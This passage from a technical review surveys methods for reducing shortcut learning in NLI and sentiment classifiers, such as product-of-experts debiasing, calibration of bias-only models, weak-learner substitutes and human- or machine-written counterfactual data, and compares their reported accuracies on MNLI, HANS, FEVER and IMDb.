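On MNLI and QQP, any drop in accuracy from mixing is within the variation between seeds. On a dataset of abusive tweets, average accuracy fell by more than that variation, from 81.3% to 78.8%, while accuracy on the minority groups rose from 35.6% to 61.2%. Korakakis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reduce in-distribution accuracy.

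The PAWS column warrants some caution. The 52.7% for confidence regularization is well above the roughly 42% implied by the 2020 results. Even the 56.9% for mixing is below the 69% from always answering "not a duplicate".

*DBR*, also from 2025, describes a method that loses less performance on QQP but also gains less on PAWS. It finds the words that most influence a prediction, masks them in examples that look biased, and penalises the model if its probabilities change. BERT kept 90.7% on QQP, against 91.0% after ordinary training, but rose only from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS. On HANS, the same method gained 6 points with no loss on MNLI. Masking a few words may not work well when the cue is that two sentences share nearly all their words.

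In November 2026, Alavi again found that the product lowered accuracy on matched MNLI. Over three seeds, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.3% there but rose from 59.0% to 69.8% on HANS. On HANS's non-entailed pairs, it rose from 20.0% to 58.5%, which implies that accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 98% to about 81%. Further training on machine-edited pairs kept MNLI accuracy at 84.5%, but the best such run scored only 64.7% on HANS.

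Replacing BERT with a newer pretrained model, DeBERTa-v3-base, improved scores more than any of these methods. In the same experiments, DeBERTa scored 90.2% on MNLI and 77.3% on HANS after ordinary training, higher on both than every version of BERT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger language model that Alavi prompted without training it on MNLI, scored 82.2% on HANS but only 73.8% on MNLI.

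## What happens when the bias-only model is wrong or missing

Dividing out a bias-only model's probabilities exactly cancels a cue's effect only if those probabilities are correct. Suppose that "not" in a hypothesis makes contradiction 80% likely and each other label 10% likely, but the bias-only model gives 0.95 to contradiction and 0.025 to each of the others. For a pair with no other evidence, an unbiased main model would give each label a probability of one third. A main model trained in a product of experts instead learns probabilities proportional to 0.8/0.95, 0.1/0.025 and 0.1/0.025, which come to about 10%, 45% and 45%. It therefore treats "not" as evidence against contradiction, and predicts contradiction only if the rest of the text favours that label over each alternative by more than 4.75 to 1.

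If the bias-only model's predictions are not confident enough, training corrects too little for the bias and the main classifier still relies partly on the cue, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment with two planted tokens.

### When wrong confidence does damage

Xiong and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2021. Their theorem assumes two equally common labels, a cue that is independent of the rest of the text given the label, and a main model that fits the training distribution perfectly. Take all the examples for which the bias-only model gives the first label the same probability $l$. The calibration error of this group is the gap between $l$ and the share of the group that really has that label. Once the gap passes a threshold, the main model agrees less often, as the gap grows, with the label that the stable part of the text supports. (Strictly, the proof shows only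 that agreement can't improve.)

With two labels, the main model chooses the first label whenever that label's true probability, given the whole text, is above $l$. To ignore the cue, it should use $b$, the probability that the cue alone implies, as the threshold instead. It therefore mislabels every example whose true probability falls between $b$ and $l$. If $b$ is 0.8 and $l$ is 0.95, these are the examples whose stable part alone makes the first label between 50% and 83% likely.

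The threshold exists partly because the bias-only model may give the same $l$ to examples whose cues differ in strength, so no single value is right for all of them. The threshold is also higher when the text leaves little doubt about the label. If the stable part always made one label at least 83% likely, the error in this example would be harmless. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this is why calibration gave inconsistent gains in their image experiments, since people disagree more about entailment than about whether a picture shows a bird.

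An overconfident bias-only model also lowers the main model's accuracy on in-distribution data. A second theorem shows that the main model's answer differs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the bias-only model gives that best answer a higher probability than the whole text justifies. At $l=0.8$, the main model does not predict the first label on examples where the whole text makes that label between 50% and 80% likely. At $l=0.95$, this range widens to between 50% and 95%.

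### Calibrating before debiasing

Xiong and colleagues found that the usual bias-only models are poorly calibrated. On MNLI, a model built on word overlap was overconfident and a hypothesis-only model was underconfident. They therefore added a calibration stage between training the bias-only model and training the main model, and tried two standard methods for it.

Temperature scaling divides all the bias-only model's scores by one number, the temperature, as Kumar and colleagues did with their trained models. A temperature of about 1.75 would turn the probabilities above from 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 into 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the log-probabilities by a learned matrix before applying softmax again. Unlike temperature scaling, it can correct each label differently and change the predicted label.

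The table gives average accuracy over five runs for BERT trained in a product of experts. The bias-only model received only the claim for FEVER and only overlap features for MNLI.

| Bias-only model | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 87.1 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| Uncalibrated | 84.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 82.8 | 68.1 |
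| Temperature scaling | 82.0 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 87.1 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 84.1 | 70.7 |

Temperature scaling is the cleaner test of the theory because it changes only confidence, and its gains are small. The extra point on HANS is well within the standard deviation of about 3 points. Dirichlet calibration did better, and it reduced the calibration error on FEVER from 7.1 to 1.7, compared with 6.2 for temperature scaling. But it also raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so some of its benefit may come from a better bias-only model and not from better confidence. The full recovery on FEVER is also partly due to a difference in label frequencies between the training and development sets, which Xiong and colleagues give as the reason some calibrated runs beat ordinary training there.

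The hypothesis-only model is underconfident, so calibration raises its confidence, which the second theorem predicts will hurt performance on familiar data. MNLI accuracy did fall by half a point with Dirichlet calibration, while accuracy on the hard subset did not change.

Calibration made Learned-Mixin worse on HANS, by almost 3 points with the Dirichlet method. The theorems don't cover Learned-Mixin. Dividing scores by a temperature $T$ is the same as fixing Learned-Mixin's gate at $1/T$, so a trainable gate can undo the correction.

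### A small network instead of a named bias

Calibration doesn't help a developer who doesn't know what the bias is. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues replaced the hand-built model with TinyBERT, a pretrained network with two layers and about 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million. They trained it on the same full premises and hypotheses as the main model, so only its size restricted it. They then froze it and used it in an ordinary product of experts.

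A small network might learn shortcuts first because they take little computation. Detecting "never" only requires checking for one word, and counting shared words is not much harder. Working out who paid whom requires combining words with their order and grammatical roles, which is difficult with only two layers. Larger networks also tend to rely on simpler features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which networks relied more on features with a linear relation to the label than on features that need a more complex transformation. Networks sometimes rely on one feature even when another predicts the label better.

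TinyBERT scored 67% on MNLI. On HANS, it scored 99.8% on the entailed pairs and 0.4% on the others, so it relied almost entirely on word overlap there.

Sanh and colleagues sorted by hand 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT had got wrong with high confidence, to see what else it had learned. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and most of these pairs shared at least five words. Together, the two known cues account for 86% of the errors. However, the analysis had no comparison group, and many correctly classified pairs must also share five words. Sanh and colleagues were also looking for biases that others had already described, although they noticed a possible new one, in which words such as "dull" and "boring" led to predictions of contradiction.

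Some of the errors are useful counterexamples. In one, the premise says that Jon stood in silence, which entails the hypothesis "Jon didn't say anything" despite the negation. Others look like labelling mistakes. In one of these, the premise asks what explains a book's "stunning logical inconsistencies", and the label says this entails that nothing can explain them. The product gives both kinds of example a large gradient. Sanh and colleagues found that the confident errors fall in a region of the data that earlier work had linked to mislabelled examples.

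Over six runs, the product raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4% and lowered it on entailed pairs from 98.1% to 81.1%. On the hard subset of MNLI, which targets hypothesis cues, accuracy went from 77.0% to 76.5%, so the method reduced only one of the two biases that TinyBERT had learned. Adding some ordinary cross-entropy to the loss gave 77.6% on the hard subset and recovered 2 of the 3 points lost on MNLI, but accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs fell back to 41.4%. In transfer from SNLI, the product gained 4 points on the science questions in SciTail and lost 6 on a general diagnostic set.

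The size of the weak model matters a great deal. Sanh and colleagues tried versions of BERT with up to 41.4 million parameters. With the largest, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs, 3% on entailed ones and 28% on MNLI. It had learned to reject almost every entailment, and its MNLI score was below the 33% expected from guessing. The largest weak model had learned much of the task, so combining the two models' predictions in a product reduced the training signal for the main model to learn it. A weak model that perfectly captured the training probabilities would leave the main model with a uniform output. A score below chance requires something that pushes the main model towards wrong answers, and an overconfident weak model would do that in the way Xiong and colleagues describe.

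### Too little data, or a partner trained alongside

In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues limited the bias-only model's training data instead of its network size. They had first added a label code to 30% of MNLI hypotheses and found that, early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the code was right and almost 0% where it was wrong. So their bias-only model was a full-size BERT trained for three passes on only 2,000 MNLI examples.

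In their 2020 work on mixed capacity ensembles, Clark and colleagues tried freezing a separately trained small model and always got poor results, sometimes close to chance. They concluded that the small model had learned far more than the bias. Training the two models together avoids this, because the large model can take over the complex patterns while the small one is still learning. The small model's own loss has a weight of only 0.2, just enough that the small model, rather than the large one, tends to learn the simple patterns. When both models were the same size, the results were often worse than with no debiasing.

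The table shows how BERT's accuracy changed when debiasing replaced ordinary training. The first row is from Clark and colleagues' 2019 experiments with a named bias.

| Source of the bias signal | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built overlap features | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| TinyBERT, all training data | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| Small bag-of-words partner, trained jointly | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |

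On HANS, the two frozen substitutes did as well as a model designed around overlap, but they lowered MNLI accuracy two or three times as much. The joint partner lowered MNLI accuracy less, but it also improved HANS results less. It was also a compromise for hypothesis cues. Its 2-point gain on a hard subset was about half that of a product with a hypothesis-only model, but that product lowered accuracy on the full test data to 76.9%.

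A substitute that targets no particular bias may transfer better to other datasets. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested it on four other NLI datasets without tuning. With a bias-only model based on word overlap, accuracy rose on two of them and fell on two, for an average gain of about 0.4 points. With the model trained on 2,000 examples, accuracy rose on all four, by an average of 1.1 points.

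The weak model has to be confident enough to carry information about the cue, but no more confident than its accuracy warrants. Utama and colleagues deliberately made theirs overconfident, choosing settings that put more than 90% of its predictions above 0.9 confidence, although it was right only 60% to 70% of the time. Xiong and colleagues calibrated a model of the same design with temperature scaling, which raised accuracy on HANS from 69.0% to 69.9% and on MNLI from 80.7% to 82.1%, so the overconfidence was not helping. The two findings are compatible because Utama and colleagues were comparing their model with one trained for a single pass, which gave most of its answers a probability of around 0.4. That is close to uniform, and a nearly uniform bias-only model barely changes ordinary training.

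### Is what is easy also biased?

All three substitutes assume that a weak model learns mainly bias, but their own results cast doubt on this. Utama and colleagues trained ten of their 2,000-example models and tested them on the MNLI pairs that simple overlap features get wrong. The models scored between 56% and 59%, far above the 33% expected from guessing. On the pairs that hypothesis cues get wrong, they scored 48% to 50%. Other cues could explain some of this, but the models probably learned something about entailment too.

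Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested the related assumption that an ordinary BERT uses the shortcut on every example where a biased model can. They took the MNLI and FEVER examples that both models classified correctly, removed one word at a time, and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. Two people then judged whether the models had relied on similar evidence in 1,000 of these examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar classified the rest using a threshold fitted to those judgments.

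On about a third of the examples, BERT relied on different words than the biased model did. With TinyBERT on FEVER, the share was close to half. For one contradiction, the biased model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. The two models differed most often when the evidence supported the claim and least often when the evidence refuted it, so for many contradictions BERT used the same cue as the biased model.

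Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving all these examples less weight wastes training data. They acknowledge that BERT may have been using a different bias. Their finding is also stronger evidence against deletion and reweighting than against the product. In theory, the product needs only the right probabilities for the cue, whether or not BERT would have used the cue on a given example.

A feature that is easy to learn can also be necessary for the right prediction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish irrelevant features, such as punctuation in a review, from features such as negation, whose effect depends on context. A good classifier should ignore irrelevant features, but even a perfect one has to use negation. A weak learner's confidence can't show which kind of feature it relied on.

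The problem is obvious in sentiment classification. The ten top-ranked features that Ravuru and Srivastava's automatic search found in SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, include "excellent", "enjoyable", "awful" and "worst". These words predict the label easily because they express the sentiment. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares two views of spurious correlation. On one view, every simple correlation between a word and a label in a language task is spurious. On the causal view, a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation, so the correlation between "excellent" and the label would not be spurious. Because Ravuru and Srivastava's features are readable rules, a developer can at least spot "excellent" and remove it from the bias-only model, which isn't possible with TinyBERT's probabilities.

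A weak model might also miss some shortcuts, because not all of them are easy to learn. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models can learn a shortcut that is no simpler than the real evidence, for example if the real evidence is noisier. Clark and colleagues accept this risk because they think models are less likely to fit complex biases.

### Automatic detection since 2025

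Recent methods have kept the auxiliary model and changed how it finds the bias. The word-masking method of *DBR* selects the three words in each example that contribute most to an ordinarily trained BERT's score for the correct label as candidates for masking. A one-layer network predicts the label from BERT's representations of those words alone, and its confidence determines how often training masks them. Using this confidence seems to matter, since masking the words in every example left accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric at BERT's original 55.1%, while masking them according to the network's confidence raised it to 59.2%.

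The network classified 97% of MNLI examples correctly after training on only 2,000, which *DBR* presents as evidence that it captures shortcuts well. But the test examples came from MNLI's training set, on which BERT had already trained for twelve epochs, and the method had used the correct labels to choose the words. BERT's representations of almost any three words might therefore reveal the label, whether or not the words are a shortcut.

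Other methods, such as Just Train Twice (2021), use the first model's mistakes. Just Train Twice trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. In a comparison in *Let Samples Speak* (2025), it raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group of MNLI examples from 68.1% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 82.1% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose 12 points and average accuracy fell about 1. But *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) points out that such methods need validation data with the bias already labelled, to decide when to stop training the first model and how many copies to add. They therefore still need much of the prior knowledge that automatic detection was supposed to replace.

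Two papers cast doubt on the signal itself. In image experiments, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that what a network learns most readily can be a mixture of the shortcut and the real features. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, found that common measures of an example's difficulty depend largely on its spurious features and only weakly on how hard its real content is. For example, a pair may be easy because it contains "not" but still be worth keeping because it requires difficult reasoning from a model that ignores the word. They therefore score the two kinds of difficulty separately and choose informative examples both with and without the shortcut. Ordinary training on the selected examples, sometimes only 10% of the data, outperformed the debiasing methods they compared it with.

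## Counterfactual examples written by people and machines

The second family of remedies starts from the words that should determine the label, rather than from the cue, as the methods described so far do. A word is causal if changing it alone would change the correct label. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) uses the film review "This Spielberg film was wonderful" as an example. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" makes the review negative, so "wonderful" is causal. Changing "Spielberg" to another director's name leaves the review positive, although a classifier may have learned to associate the name with praise.

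Counterfactual examples apply the definition to training. Suppose 100 training reviews mention Spielberg and 80 of them are positive. If someone edits a copy of each review just enough to reverse its sentiment, the copies add 20 positive and 80 negative reviews that still mention him. The name now occurs 100 times with each label, so it no longer predicts the label. This works even if nobody suspected that the name was a cue.

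### Reviews and sentence pairs edited by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers replaced adjectives or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". Others put quotation marks around words of praise to suggest sarcasm. The final dataset has 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing, each with an edited counterpart.

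Two workers edited each review, and the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25% on average. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review, and each edit uses only some of them.

The table shows accuracy on the original and edited test reviews. The SVM is a linear classifier whose only input is how often each word occurs.

| Training reviews | SVM: original / edited (%) | BERT: original / edited (%) |
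|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7 / 87.3 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because the training sets are the same size. Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered accuracy on original reviews by less than 2 points. It raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points for the SVM and 9 for BERT. Words such as "horror" and "romantic", which had strongly influenced the SVM, stopped predicting sentiment because the workers had left them in place.

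The edited test reviews are a biased test of training on edited reviews, since the same pool of workers wrote both sets under the same instructions. An SVM trained on edited reviews scored 91% on other edited reviews, while one trained on originals scored 80% on other originals, so the edited reviews probably express sentiment in more obvious words. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. BERT trained with the edits scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on tweets and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3% when trained with the same number of original reviews.

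For NLI, the workers started from 1,666 SNLI training pairs. They edited the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise, which produced 6,664 new pairs. Other workers checked the labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data. The full study, including the reviews, cost $10,778.

BERT trained on all 8,300 pairs scored 64.6% on test pairs with edited premises, compared with 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Training with the edits also raised its score on pairs with edited hypotheses from 66.1% to 69.6%, but lowered its score on ordinary SNLI from 77.8% to 73.5%. The edits weakened the hypothesis cues as well, since a recurrent network that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after ordinary training but 44.0% after training with the edits. Editing the premise leaves the same hypothesis with three different labels,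 much as in FEVER-Symmetric.

### No gain on MNLI

These NLI tests all came from SNLI or edits of it. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used MNLI to test models trained on the same data. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, repeating each round of training for a total of 20 runs.

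Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the resulting model did no better than one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On the negation stress test, it did worse than both that model and the one trained on the originals alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

Edited pairs are also less varied. The augmented set has 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. If editing a pair takes as long as writing a new one, as other work by Bowman suggests, a developer gets more varied data from new pairs. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp were for sentiment, so this result does not contradict them.

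### Why narrow edits fail

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how accurate edits can make a classifier worse. Suppose the premise describes two children eating a pizza, and an editor changes the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something". Every word except the verb now occurs with both labels. A classifier trained on this pair learns to use the verb and ignore "two", so it fails when the hypothesis mentions three children. It might have learned from unedited data that numbers matter.

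They formalise this with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and there are three groups of features: robust features that the editors change, robust features that they leave alone, and spurious features. Given the label, each group is normally distributed with unit variance around $y\mu_1$, $y\mu_2$ and $y\mu_s$. The robust and spurious features are equally informative in training, with $\|\mu_1\|^2+\|\mu_2\|^2=\|\mu_s\|^2=1$. Let $m=\|\mu_1\|^2$ be the share of the robust signal that the edits cover. Least-squares training then gives these weights:

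- Ordinary data: $\tfrac13(\mu_1,\mu_2,\mu_s)$
- Edited data: $\tfrac{1}{1+m}(\mu_1,0,0)$
- The ideal robust model: $\tfrac12(\mu_1,\mu_2,0)$

The edits remove the spurious features, but they also remove the robust features that the editors left alone, because both now occur equally with either label. If the spurious features are random at test time, the mean squared difference from the ideal model's output is $1/6$ for ordinary data and $\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$ for edited data. By this calculation, the edits do harm if they cover less than half of the robust signal. (Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77.)

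The threshold depends on the test data. If the spurious features instead indicate the wrong label, the error for ordinary data rises to $7/18$, and the edits help as soon as they cover an eighth of the signal. This may be why the same training data did well on edited texts, where old cues often indicate the wrong label, but did not improve results on MNLI.

To test the idea on real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits of SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy on three types of edit, averaged over five seeds.

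| Training data | Words replaced (%) | Words inserted (%) | Negation changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions but lowered it by 7 points on replaced words and 14 on negation. Training on phrase replacements generalized better to other types of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category. With the size of the training set fixed, accuracy on MNLI rose as the training data included more types of edit.

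On MNLI, the edits helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full edited dataset, RoBERTa scored 70.0%, compared with 73.8% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. BERT scored 60.2% with the edited data and 59.7% with the ordinary pairs, a difference within the variation between seeds. RoBERTa had more pretraining, so it may have been able to learn from ordinary SNLI what BERT would have learned from the edits.

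The edits also made known biases worse. Hypotheses with a negation are contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the edits and 63.3% without them. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment.

### Replies to the criticism

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) defend the edits in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* by checking whether people had changed the right words. They replaced words in the training reviews with random ones and tested on Yelp. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered an SVM's accuracy by 28.7 points, while replacing the other words raised it by 1.5. BERT's accuracy fell by 31.4 points in the first case and 13.6 in the second. The edited words matter most, but BERT's second loss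 suggests that the unedited words also contain useful evidence, as Joshi and He's argument requires.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human edits and changes the loss. An original text and its edited copy share their unedited words, so the weights on those words move both scores together and can't separate the pair. Cross-entropy therefore favours the edited words. PairCFR adds a contrastive loss that pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. Most of the texts it pushes apart are unrelated and differ throughout, which encourages the model to use the unedited words as well. For both sentiment and NLI, PairCFR beat the other training methods on three of four out-of-distribution test sets, though some gains were slight.

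Larger edits are another possible answer. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews more freely, which in some settings gave better results than human edits.

### Replacing causal words with antonyms

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced the human editors with a program:

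1. Train a linear classifier on the original texts and take the words with the largest weights as candidates.
2. For each candidate, look for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly the same once a candidate word is removed from each. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" are such a match. BERT representations measure the similarity.
3. Treat the candidate as causal if its best match has a similarity above 0.95.
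4. Look up antonyms, and keep those whose weight in the first classifier has the opposite sign.
5. Replace every causal word in each training text with an antonym, reverse the label, and train on the original and altered texts together.

In a book review saying that a free book "sounded boring", the program changes "boring" to "interesting" and labels the new text positive. The classifier had treated "free" as a negative cue, and training on the added texts weakened its weight from −1.41 to −0.92.

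The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy on full-length IMDb reviews and on single sentences from Amazon Kindle reviews. For the third row, people picked the causal words from the whole vocabulary, choosing 282 for IMDb and 264 for Kindle.

| Added training texts | IMDb: original / edited (%) | Kindle: original / edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 / 61.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Antonyms, automatic word list | 74.2 / 74.4 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
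| Antonyms, human word list | 77.3 / 85.7 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
| Human edits | 81.8 / 86.9 | not available |

The gains of 12 to 25 points on edited texts reported in the abstract come from the human word lists. The fully automatic version gained 13 points on these IMDb reviews, 11 on Kindle and 5.5 on single sentences from IMDb. A list of 282 words did almost as well on edited reviews as 1,707 human edits, and it takes far less work to make. Wang and Culotta say that accuracy on the original data fell slightly because the old cues still work there. But the automatic version lost over 7 points on full-length reviews, while human edits, which also weaken those cues, caused no loss. The antonyms must have done some other damage, most likely through wrong labels.

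### Contrastive training with a language model's edits

A language model can rewrite a sentence in context, without a fixed list of antonyms. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to write counterfactuals and trains the classifier to separate them from the originals.

SALAD first sorts parts of speech into causal and non-causal. It deletes all words of one kind, such as verbs, and counts that kind as causal if a trained classifier's accuracy falls by more than about a percentage point. For film reviews, the causal kinds are verbs, nouns, adjectives and adverbs. Each training text $x$ then gets two companions:

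- The positive example $x^+$ keeps the label. SALAD replaces a few random non-causal words, such as "the", with a marker for an unknown word, and chooses different words in each pass through the data.
- The negative example $x^-$ has the opposite label. GPT-4o-mini receives the text and its causal words, with an instruction to reverse the label by changing only a few of them. For NLI, it changes entailment to contradiction or the reverse, and SALAD leaves out neutral pairs.

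The contrastive loss compares distances $d$ between the classifier's representations of these texts:

$$L_{CL}=\max\big(0,\;d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+\delta\big).$$

The contrastive loss $L_{CL}$ is zero when the counterfactual is at least the margin $\delta$ farther from the original than the positive example is. If the positive example is at distance 0.2, the counterfactual is at 0.5 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.7. The total loss is $(1-\lambda)L_{CE}+\lambda L_{CL}$, where $L_{CE}$ is cross-entropy. For the film reviews and NLI, $\lambda$ was 0.9.

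Parts of speech only roughly indicate which words determine a label. "Spielberg" is a noun, so SALAD groups it with "masterpiece" and never masks it in a positive example. The name loses its link to the label only if GPT-4o-mini keeps it in the counterfactual.

The table gives accuracy for a large RoBERTa model. "Familiar" is the average over the original and human-edited tests. "Shifted" is the average over four other sentiment datasets, or over the two hard subsets of MNLI.

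| Training data and method | Sentiment: familiar / shifted (%) | NLI: familiar / shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 93.2 / 85.6 | 78.7 / 73.6 |
| With human edits | 94.3 / 88.9 | 79.9 / 71.6 |
| With GPT edits, no contrastive loss | 92.4 / 89.6 | 71.4 / 68.8 |
| SALAD | 94.8 / 92.2 | 84.7 / 74.5 |

The human edits again helped on sentiment and hurt on MNLI. GPT's edits alone lowered NLI accuracy on both kinds of test, so SALAD's gain on NLI depends on the positive examples and the contrastive loss. Even with these, SALAD beat ordinary training by less than a point on the hard MNLI subsets.

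Some of the sentiment gain may not come from counterfactuals. Adding copies with random word swaps, insertions, deletions and synonyms, with their original labels, gave 90.4% on the shifted sentiment data, which is better than human edits. C2L, an earlier contrastive method that masks causal words instead of rewriting them, averaged 6 points below SALAD across all six sentiment tests.

### When the new label is wrong

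An automatic method reverses the label even when the edit hasn't reversed the meaning, for example because the method chose the wrong word. If a program replaces "Spielberg" and reverses the label, the classifier learns the association it was supposed to avoid. Human annotators judged 27 of the 32 words that Wang and Culotta's program chose as causal for IMDb to be causal. The high similarity threshold reduces such mistakes, but it also causes the program to miss most causal words.

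Words missing from the program's list cause a second kind of error. Song and colleagues give the example of an "interesting and important film". Changing only "interesting" to "boring" leaves a mixed review, which the program would label negative. Wang and Culotta's program replaces every word on its list of 32 causal words, but a long review may praise a film in many other words. Incomplete reversals could therefore explain some of the accuracy lost on full-length reviews, but not the Kindle result, where the longer human list lowered accuracy on original sentences by more than 13 points.

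Song and colleagues search for groups of up to three words that together most affect a classifier's prediction, and replace the whole group. They make several counterfactuals of each text and learn how much weight to give each counterfactual in the loss, so that one bad edit affects training less.

SALAD relies on the prompt to produce the intended label, and neither people nor a second model checks the result. In one example, a reviewer is glad to see the "ending credits roll" after a long, boring film. In GPT's version, the film is short and exciting, and the reviewer is happy to see the "beginning credits" instead. GPT made the sentiment positive, as intended, but also changed words it could have kept. When a SALAD counterfactual has the wrong label, cross-entropy teaches the classifier the wrong answer, and the contrastive loss pushes apart texts that mean the same thing.

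Such errors can be common. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 people label counterfactuals that five open language models from 2024 wrote with prompting methods other than SALAD's. Depending on the model and method, 42% to 73% of the edited film-review sentences had changed sentiment, and 62% to 87% of the edited news texts had changed topic. In SNLI, every edit that people checked had changed the label. Newer models may do better.

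Using another model to check the labels is not very reliable. Even the best judge model's estimate of how many labels had changed differed from the human figure by 23 points on average. On film reviews, judges usually counted too many changes. Classifiers fine-tuned on the task were among the worst judges, although they were the most accurate on ordinary test data. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the results. *iFlip* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which a language model revises its counterfactual over several rounds of feedback, but this takes substantial computing time.

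Filtering does not solve the problem of narrow edits either. *DISCO* (2022) has GPT-3 write NLI counterfactuals and then uses a trained model to select the good ones, a step it calls essential. In Bae and colleagues' comparison, RoBERTa trained on DISCO's data scored 78.7% on human-edited pairs, 9 points above ordinary training, but only 68.0% on the hard MNLI subsets, almost 6 points below it. The number of counterfactuals matters too. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding valid machine-written counterfactuals equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every out-of-distribution dataset, by more than human edits did. Accuracy on those datasets started to fall when the added counterfactuals reached 85%.

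## Contrasting a text with its causal word removed

*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), short for "causally contrastive learning", avoids wrongly labelled counterfactuals by leaving the altered text unlabelled. It hides the causal word instead of reversing it. Without "wonderful", a reader can't tell whether "This Spielberg film was wonderful" was a positive review, so the altered text has no correct label. Training only pushes the classifier's representation of that text away from its representation of the original.

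Contrasting a text with a copy that hides its causal word works only if the method identifies that word correctly. A small dataset may not contain the matched texts that Wang and Culotta's program relies on. Other methods choose the words that most influence a trained classifier, but if the classifier is biased, these may include non-causal words such as "Spielberg". Choi and colleagues use influence only to decide which words to test first.

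### Finding the word

The method starts from a BERT classifier that has already learned the task in the ordinary way.

1. For each position $i$ in each training text, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to BERT's embedding there. The gradient's length $g_i$ shows how strongly a small change at that position would affect the loss. Add up these lengths for each word and rank the words by their totals.
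2. Take the highest-ranked word in a text and partly hide it. Have a second BERT, which has not been trained on the dataset, propose the four likeliest replacements.
3. Have the trained classifier label the four versions. If the labels split evenly between the classes, treat the word as causal. If not, repeat step 2 with the next word.
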